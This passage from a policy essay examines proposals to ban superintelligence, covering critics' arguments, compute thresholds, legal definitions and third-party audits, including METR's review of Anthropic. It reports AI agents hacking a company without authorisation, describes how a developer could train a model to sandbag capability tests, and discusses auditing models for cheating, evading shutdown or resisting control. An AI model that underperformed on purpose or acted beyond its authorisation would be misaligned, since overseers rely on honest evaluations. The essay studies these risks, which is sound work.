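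Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that estimating the probability of AGI risk is "not meaningful", because nobody has past data to calibrate the estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises this reasoning and groups it with Newsom's demand for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. Not knowing the probability is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of doom, but also equally a reason to distrust anyone who says the probability is low. And if the loss could happen only once, the data might come too late to use.

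### Doubts that AGI is near

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is sceptical for a different reason. He has long argued that companies will not reach human-level intelligence by enlarging language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. He thinks these systems lack a good model of the physical world and cannot plan well, so researchers will need new designs. He wants governments to regulate products that use AI and to leave research alone.

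If LeCun is right, legislators have more time and Warner's red region is further away. A ban on superintelligence alone would then do little harm for now, because it would forbid something nobody could build. His view is a stronger argument against compute thresholds and broad pauses, which would stop useful work on systems that were never going to become superintelligent.

The events of 2026 weaken the sceptical view but don't refute it. The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and the figure of 26% both come from Anthropic itself, and success in mathematics would not settle whether a system understands the physical world. But the dangers that worried people in July came from present methods, without human-level intelligence. A new design could also leave less warning, because regulators would have less experience of how it fails.

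### Who would control the technology

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. Six weeks later Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, turned this concern into a case against regulating development. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems. His main target was the paper by Anderljung and colleagues that defended licensing, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

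1. A powerful AI model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to do harm.
2. A regulator that insists on safe models therefore has to keep the public away from the full model and allow only a restricted service.
3. People with the full model can study it, modify it and use it to build better ones, so they keep gaining on everyone else.
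4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few companies and officials with full access may become more powerful than any state, and others will try to steal the model or get themselves into those positions.

Howard thinks strict rules would merely be wasteful if AI never becomes very powerful, so he expects licensing to do the most damage in the situation its supporters fear, where AI does become that powerful. He would rather let many people study and use open models, because most people are not malicious and could help find and counter threats. Under his approach, governments would punish harmful uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

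The argument is stronger against licensing than against a ban. If nobody may build a superintelligence, no company has privileged access to one. But somebody has to enforce the ban, and Howard thought that effective control of training would eventually require monitoring personal computers. Bostrom similarly worries that the system for enforcing a pause could push society in a totalitarian direction. By Howard's reasoning, an exemption for national security would be even worse, since it would leave the state with the only full models.

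Leaving development lawful doesn't prevent concentration either. Howard himself describes how companies with more data and better models can use them to pull further ahead, which would happen even without a licensing board. He estimated in 2023 that a company could join the leaders for about $100 million. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 share sale, which suggests that competing now costs far more. The small gap between open-weight and closed models supports his case, but it could also give dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them. A thousand well-meaning biologists with an open model might still fail to stop one person from releasing a pathogen.

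Recent government conduct better supports his fear of the state. In May 2026 the Knight Institute essay called the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk a worrying example of official control. The Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign nationals followed in June. These cases show that officials can use their power over AI companies aggressively, but also that they already have considerable power without a licensing law.

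Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do nothing until somebody uses them, has held up less well. He could fairly reply that OpenAI was using its agents when it tested them in July. But developers routinely run their models during training and testing, and if that counts as use, rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, where Howard did not want regulators to interfere.

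### Relying on existing law and companies' responsibility

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has criticised predictions of catastrophe and argued that companies make AI safer as they improve it. The Trump administration has opposed mandatory licensing and tried to limit state AI laws, while asking companies to accept voluntary controls. Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026, although it mainly supplies the chips that other companies use to build frontier models. It has an obvious interest in those companies continuing to build them.

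Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, has developed the reasoning behind this position more fully. He wants "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards, according to the essay *Radical Optionality*. The essay also reports that the position's supporters expect competition to reward companies that develop AI responsibly. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, and victims can sue a careless company. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and banks can supervise AI in their own fields, where they know what can go wrong, while a new agency might take years to learn as much. Voluntary standards are also easier to revise than statutes. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, adds that professional bodies have already developed important norms for acceptable uses of AI and help to coordinate the response to its risks.

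The argument that liability will make developers careful is quite persuasive for ordinary harms, but it fails for the largest ones. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds its assets, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. Existing law may also miss some smaller cases. American hacking law mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so prosecutors might struggle to apply it to a developer whose AI agents broke in without being told to.

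Developers have become less willing to defend this position. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, and Amodei now wants the authorities to be able to stop a training run. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already asked for government help in pacing development. Some of them may want rules that hurt their rivals, but the argument against new rules relies on these same people to act responsibly. Anthropic's voluntary delay is the best recent evidence for that argument.

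### Code and free speech

Some opponents also argue that the US Constitution protects the publication of code and models as speech. The closest precedent is the dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when the federal government classed encryption software as a weapon under export rules and investigated a programmer who had released some of it. Court rulings and policy changes eventually removed most of the restrictions. Federal appeals courts have since accepted that code can be protected speech but have still let Congress restrict what code does, as in a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs.

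A ban on publishing a model's parameters would therefore face a serious challenge. A ban on training would be easier to defend, since the government could say it was regulating an industrial process, not the expression of an idea. Disclosure laws raise the opposite problem because they make companies speak. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to block a California law on disclosing training data. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, has urged the court to refuse, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page.

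### Where the opponents disagree

Two arguments against a ban, that it would forgo AI's benefits and that AI is a "normal technology", are hard to combine in their strongest forms. If AI will spread over decades like earlier inventions, a ban would not deprive anyone of a 1,400-year life. But a superintelligence that could soon abolish ageing would not be a normal technology, and its dangers would deserve to be taken as seriously as its benefits. Opponents can consistently reject a ban in both cases, but they need a different reason for each.

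They also disagree about rules short of a ban. Thierer would rely on existing law and voluntary standards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept transparency and auditing requirements, and want legal protection for independent safety researchers. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Howard would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks and audits before some connections. So Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of licensing, could support much of what California and Illinois now require, and Howard could support some of it. The White House, however, has tried to limit state laws.

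Howard and Bostrom disagree most sharply about what to do with a very powerful model once it exists. Howard hopes developers will publish such models so that everyone can use them. Bostrom wants the option of a pause before deployment, which developers lose once thousands of people have copied the model.

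## Can the systems to be banned be defined?

A ban, a licence and a disclosure law all need a legal test for which systems they cover, but a badly drawn test does the most damage in a ban. If the test wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer would have to do some unnecessary paperwork under a disclosure law, but could be committing a crime under a ban. If the test misses a dangerous model, anyone may keep building it despite the ban.

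Legislators can define the systems to be banned by the compute used to build them, by what they can do, or by the size of the company that develops them. Warner suggested using compute.

### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and the amount of text its developer used can estimate its training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are pieces of text, usually a word or part of a word. For each token, the model makes a prediction using roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

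Two of the Llama 3 models that Meta published in 2024 fall on either side of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. One has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The largest has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. Both are well below the 10²⁶ in the American state laws.

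The formula can mislead someone who doesn't know how a model works. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate of its training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. A regulator who counted every parameter would get 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model well above the threshold. Warner's other suggestion, a limit on "complexity", would have the same problem. The most obvious measure of complexity is the number of parameters, which would rank DeepSeek-V3 above Meta's largest model, although Meta's took more than ten times as much compute.

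### Thresholds in laws and bills

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a model can be dangerous in one field without being large. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who proposed licences in 2023, returned to the 10²⁶ threshold in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Their bill would make developers above that threshold take part in a federal testing programme before releasing a model. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill sets a lower threshold. Its pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard and a Chinese-language report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

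Under a trigger of 10²⁵, a hospital that adapted Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to its own records during the pause would break the law, even though the model is more than two years old and anyone can already download it. The hospital could still legally adapt the 70-billion-parameter version. Banning adaptation of the larger model in this case seems unlikely to make anyone safer.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

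*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the best-known defence of these thresholds. It argued that compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, and it is a number, so a developer and an official can check whether they agree on it. Unlike the result of a capability test, it is also available before training begins, which is important to anyone who wants to ban development and not only release.

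But Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold should prompt a notification, an evaluation or a risk assessment, and officials should use the results to decide what safeguards it needs. They warned against using compute alone to make that decision. Warner's suggestion to ban algorithms above "a certain amount of compute" would use it that way, as would a pause that starts automatically at 10²⁵. Their paper therefore supports the European and Californian use of thresholds much better than it supports a ban.

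Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, doubted even the more modest use. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model of 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released seven months later. Llama 3 had fewer parameters and also used about a fifth of the compute. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion, which, given their parameter counts, works out to 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama.

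Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Her employer built relatively small models and had some stake in the argument. But her main prediction, that developers would get more out of less training compute, has held up well.

### How quickly a threshold ages

Suppose that a developer needs 10²⁵ operations today to build a model with some dangerous ability. As researchers find better methods and better data, later developers will need fewer. If the requirement falls k-fold each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

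t = ln 10 / ln k years.

If the compute needed to build a given model falls 3-fold a year, a tenfold drop takes about 2.1 years. At 6-fold a year it takes 1.3 years, and at 60-fold it takes less than 7 months. A developer could then build the same model with a tenth of the compute and stay well below the threshold.

The slowest of these rates has the most evidence behind it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a nearly 3-fold fall each year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. A rate of 6-fold is slightly above that range but still plausible, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Ho and others that placed many tests on one scale,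 gave higher estimates than the 2024 paper.

The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher's LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and is tentative, as the "might" in the title indicates. Scher estimated the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an ability that a leading model already has. Followers can copy the leader's published methods and train on its models' outputs, so they may well progress faster than the field as a whole. Catch-up progress also matters most for a ban, because a legislature that stopped the leaders would still have to worry about everyone behind them.

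The true rate could also be lower than 3-fold for some developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues reran experiments on the main innovations of the period and concluded that much of the gain appears only at large scale, so small developers may have benefited less than the average suggests. No single rate is therefore reliable enough to write into a statute. Depending on the estimate, a threshold would need revision every two years or twice a year.

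A threshold can also become too strict. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four- to five-fold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, and it still misses efficient dangerous ones. A regulator would have to keep raising the threshold to cover only the frontier, but keep lowering it to stop a fixed dangerous ability.

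Supporters of a ban want the second, but it causes problems within a few years. If the compute required falls 3-fold a year, a line at 10²⁵ operations has to come down to about 10²³ after four years. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020 that struggled with simple arithmetic, took about 3 × 10²³. Developers used compute less efficiently then, so a ban at the lower line would cover GPT-3 and many other old models that nobody fears. Legislators could exempt models built before a certain date, but then they would be judging models by something other than compute.

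Of the two American bills, the Sanders-Casar bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. That is fast enough to keep up with most of these estimates, but it gives one official great power over what is legal. The U.S. Senate bill lets the energy secretary propose a new definition, which takes effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it becomes law. That is almost as slow as passing another Act. The testing programme would last seven years, and if the 3-fold trend held, developers at the end would need only about 5 × 10²² operations to match what 10²⁶ could do at the start.

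### Compute that nobody counts

Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it use more computation on each question. OpenAI reported when it released o1 in September 2024 that the model answered hard mathematical problems more accurately the longer it reasoned. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Meta's largest Llama needs about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A thousand-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a million tokens of reasoning take a thousand times as many. The model's training compute is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in both cases.

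In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1, which it made by giving DeepSeek-V3 some further training in reasoning at length, performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold. A threshold also does not account for how many copies of a model a developer runs, because a thousand copies have the same training compute as one. The July 2026 incident involved more than 1,000 OpenAI agents.

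Legislators could count the compute used to run a model, but the total would mostly measure the model's popularity. Meta's largest Llama would reach 10²⁵ operations after generating about 12 trillion tokens, whether people had used it to plan a cyberattack or to help millions of children with their homework. Nobody could know the total in advance, either. The U.S. Senate bill defines "computing power" to include the resources used to deploy and run a model, but its threshold counts only the computing power used in training, which is probably sensible but leaves the gap open.

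### Three definitions of superintelligence

A capability test directly addresses what worries people, but it is hard to write. The table compares the definition that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026, the one in the bill they introduced on 23 September, and the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

| | Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September | Sanders-Casar bill, as introduced | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
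|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds it across most domains | Matches or exceeds it across most domains or tasks |
| Other characteristics | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government | Can work autonomously for long stretches on broad objectives; might be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control |
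| How many must a system have? | Either | Either | All three |
| What follows? | A ban | A ban | Study and advice to Congress |

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition in those three weeks. Their earlier summary would have covered a system that matched people across "a broad range" of tasks, which many would say ChatGPT already does. The later wording, from the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed people across most domains.

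Even the narrower version doesn't specify which people a system must outperform. Frontier models can already answer more questions about law, chemistry and history than an average adult, so a prosecutor might argue that they exceed human performance in most domains. Compared with the best specialist in each field, they might exceed it in very few. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this ambiguity by referring to all humans. The result also depends on how someone divides human thought into domains, because a language model would do better on a list of twenty kinds of written work than on one that includes calming an upset child or finding a fault in a boiler.

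The second part of the Sanders-Casar definition covers, according to the Los Angeles Times, a system able "to plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Nobody can test for this by experiment, and whether a system qualifies depends partly on the world outside it, since a model that could disable a badly defended power grid may be harmless against a well-defended one. The wording might also cover a narrow tool that could design a sufficiently lethal virus but couldn't hold a conversation. Such a tool may be worth banning, but it isn't superintelligence in the usual sense.

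Hawley and Blumenthal's definition requires three characteristics together, but it is less strict than it sounds, because the third requires only that a system could "potentially exhibit" the capacity to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" get around human control. An official could fairly argue that some models of 2026 have all three. This vagueness does little harm because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. Its programme would assess how likely superintelligence is and draw up options for Congress, possibly including nationalisation. The bill defines loss of control just as broadly, to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot writing 300 words when asked for 200. That breadth is harmless in a category for collecting data, but a ban that used the same definition would cover every chatbot.

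Sobel could introduce his British bill without settling such questions, because the Ten Minute Rule requires only a title at first and lets an MP supply the clauses before the second reading. MPs can therefore support a ban in principle before they agree on the wording of a definition, which caused problems for the American sponsors.

### The precursor list

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. Others are deceiving humans, evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. HK01 also lists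 recursive self-improvement. Casar told reporters that the bill targets that process, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, but Schlangen found that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use:

1. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of the listed characteristics.
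2. The sponsors' own press release states that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI.
3. Both abilities are on the list.
4. The bill would therefore ban today's frontier models.

The sponsors could dispute the third step as it applies to research. A court might decide that a model automates AI research only if it can do nearly all of it, just as a dishwasher automates a job in a restaurant but not the restaurant. Anthropic's figure of 26% would then fall well short. It is harder to argue that models don't "greatly accelerate" research, although Schlangen allows that people could debate whether METR's recent finding of faster progress at Anthropic would qualify.

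The reply doesn't work for hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July without authorisation, which clearly demonstrates the capacity. One characteristic is enough for a system to fall under the definition, so the objection holds for at least some current models. The problem may be even wider, because a narrow program for designing proteins could fall under the item on biological weapons.

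Casar might not object to that, since he said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities" besides superintelligence. The new department would supervise their removal, so he could argue that a company should remove a model's hacking ability and keep the rest. But the skill that lets a model break into a computer also lets it find flaws for the computer's owner to fix, and nobody has shown that developers can reliably remove one use and keep the other. If they can't, the bill is in effect a ban on frontier AI as it exists now, and the sponsors ought to defend it as one. The word "possess" would also extend the bill from developers to anyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model.

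Schlangen also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done, but this part of the objection is weaker. Governments restrict explosives and dangerous viruses without waiting for each owner to hurt someone, and if a loss of control might be permanent, a law that applied only after the harm would be useless. The phrase "could lead to" is the real problem, because almost any mental ability, including reading, could lead to superintelligence. The phrase matters little if the six items are a complete list, but if they are only examples, developers cannot know what is illegal.

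The same problem would affect a smaller bill. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which does not define the term.

### Could a test of general intelligence settle it?

One remedy would be to replace these phrases with a score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes one that legislators might borrow. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Following a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, it divides cognition into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5,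 which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored a little under 60%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

This would improve on the bills because it specifies which people to compare a system with and which abilities to count. A legislature that wanted to ban systems "as smart or smarter" than people, in Warner's phrase, could set the limit at 100%. But an educated adult also gets 100%, so the score cannot distinguish a system that equals such a person from one that far exceeds every human. Legislators who wanted to allow AGI and ban only superintelligence would need a different test.

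A total score can also hide a dangerous ability. A system with no long-term memory could score at most 90% and still be the best hacker in the world. If a ban applied only at 100%, a developer would have a reason to leave out one component, pass as harmless and add the component later. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition covers this case by including AI that someone "can easily" modify to qualify, but an official would then have to predict the effect of a modification that nobody has made.

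Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but a legal maximum score would reward them for scoring badly. A developer could train a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Officials could respond by keeping the questions secret and testing the model themselves. The model would already exist by then, so a ban based on test scores could prevent its release but not its development.

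### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, who criticised the Statement on Superintelligence for its lack of detail, has suggested a way round some of these difficulties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers according to the characteristics of the company, such as high annual spending on AI research. The rules would cover everything relevant that the company does, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally.

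A threshold based on a company's spending deals well with the weaknesses of compute thresholds. A company cannot escape the law by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, or by running a thousand copies, because its spending stays the same. Accountants know how to measure spending, and nobody has to revise the threshold whenever researchers find a better algorithm. Small companies and universities know in advance that the rules don't apply to them. The revenue threshold in the American state laws and the research-spending threshold in Anthropic's framework already use part of this idea.

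However, a company's size is a poor guide to whether it might build something dangerous cheaply. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding the research that led up to it. A company could pay for more than a hundred such runs for less than $1 billion. Owners might also split a laboratory into several firms, which is why the state laws count affiliates' revenue.

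This weakness is tolerable in a disclosure law, because the largest companies do most of the frontier work and a law that covers them covers most of the risk. A legislature can reasonably require fewer reports from small companies, but a ban on superintelligence would have to apply to companies of every size. An entity-based ban would also still need to define the forbidden system, because its aim wouldn't be to prohibit large companies.

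Legislators could use spending and compute to decide which developers must announce their plans and submit to tests, and a capability-based definition to decide what nobody may build. This follows Heim and Koessler's advice about filters, and it would spare the hospital with its two-year-old Llama. But officials would have to judge frontier systems one at a time, and before training if they wanted to prevent development. Westover and Sheffield argued for a ban on the grounds that officials cannot do this reliably.

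## What an audit can and cannot establish

Judging frontier systems one at a time works only if someone can find out what each system is like. Most governments have few people who can do this, so proposals for licences and disclosure rely heavily on outside auditors.

Auditors can examine the model, for instance by testing whether it can break into a well-defended network. They can examine the company's practices, such as how it guards the model's parameters and investigates incidents. They can also compare the company's published claims with its internal records.

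A good result on one of these matters is weak evidence about the others. A company can be careful and still build a dangerous model, or be careless and still describe its safety programme accurately. Similarly, a financial auditor can certify that a failing company's accounts are correct, because the auditor is checking the accounts and not its business decisions. Warner complained in 2023 that nobody could give a good scientific justification for thinking that AGI would be safe. An auditor can check a justification that a company offers, but cannot make up for the lack of one.

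### Levels of access

What auditors can learn depends on what the company lets them see. Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The table uses their categories and adds interviews with staff.

| Access | What it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black box") | Failures that the auditor's questions happen to provoke | Abilities the model doesn't display, and the causes of its failures |
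| Queries plus some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning ("grey box") | Signs of cheating or of holding back | Anything the model does not write down |
| Weights and internal activity ("white box") | Abilities behind trained refusals, and weaknesses that only stronger attacks expose | How the company trained the model and how it uses it |
| Training data, code, documents and internal test results ("outside the box") | Whether the model saw the test questions in training, and what the company already knew | Whatever nobody recorded |
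| Staff | Informal practices, private doubts and commercial pressure | Whatever staff do not know or will not say |

If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, auditors who can only ask it questions cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned not to share it. If they can also adjust its weights, they can train it to stop refusing and ask again. This matters because someone who stole the model could do the same.

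Companies worry that auditors with this much access will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues discussed ways to reduce that risk, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or run their analyses through an interface that doesn't give them a copy of the weights. They also argued that auditors should state what access they had, since "we found no problem" means much less after a week of questioning the model than after a month with the weights and training records.

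Even modest extra access can change what auditors are able to conclude. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had access to the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), examining this reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, though this assurance depended on OpenAI answering accurately.

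In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) turned differences like these into a scale of four assurance levels in their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, much like the outside testing that companies already allow. At level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Countries would need this level to trust each other's compliance with a treaty. The paper proposes level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A scale like this lets readers see how much assurance an audit provides without studying its methods.

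### Standards for auditors and standards for safety

Existing standards for AI audits mostly concern how auditors should work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) names two. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. STREAM sets out what a developer should report about its evaluations so that readers can judge them. Neither standard sets a safety threshold, so an evaluation could meet both and still leave open whether the model is safe enough to release.

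Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks people are discussing audits that the science can't yet support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she calls the study of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model better behaved or only better at those tests.

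Her point applies much less to practices than to models. Security engineers know how to check whether a company encrypts its files and limits who can copy them, and anyone with the records can check whether it delayed a launch as promised. So audits could already enforce definite commitments. But auditors have no comparable standard for deciding whether a model would ever resist its developers, and writing "passed" on the report would hide the uncertainty from the people who most need to know about it. For now, publishing the evidence and reasoning and letting other researchers argue about them would be more honest.

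### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's 2026 review of Anthropic is the best example so far of what a deep audit can find. It examined how fast the company's research was moving, and especially how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding it up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

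Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, measures of how efficiently the company trained its models, figures on AI use, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but not some particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented".

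METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

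| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with different choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |

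An estimate of 1.9 implies that Anthropic made nearly two years' progress, at the old rate, in one year. But under some reasonable choices in the analysis, progress hardly accelerated. The figure across all developers is lower, and METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons for caution: the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

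METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. Also, a programmer who writes code 12 times faster doesn't make the company 12 times faster if everyone then has to wait for a large training run to finish.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably been important in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and seldom contributes on its own.

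The 80% figure is the weakest of METR's main findings. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved over the same months without its AI, and METR did not run an experiment in which some teams stopped using it. The estimate that the pace roughly doubled has better support, because it comes from scores that METR could examine and reanalyse.

Access also affected the result. One of Anthropic's system cards had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training two of them between August and October, while METR was there. Someone who studied only public models might not have noticed any lasting change of pace.

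Still, METR depended on Anthropic for most of what it saw. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. They were probably the best people to ask, and there is no sign that they misled anyone. But an auditor that relies on a company for its records would find it hard to notice if the selection were misleading, so the review was far from AVERI's level 4.

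### Checking a published claim

METR used the same access to check a public claim by Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

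The public sentence was true if 1.97 was right, but many readers would have imagined a much lower figure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". An auditor who checked only for false statements could have passed the report. To find the misleading statement, METR had to compare the public report with another version, which only Anthropic could supply.

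In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR had also reviewed the previous risk report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises that report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR later found in the autumn. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report, and wrote a second version of its review to account for the planned changes. Auditors can therefore improve a company's published reports even if they have no power over what it builds.

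METR published its verdict on the July models in November, sixteen weeks later, when Anthropic already had newer ones. If capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, a four-month review leaves outsiders as far behind as an eight-month review once did.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

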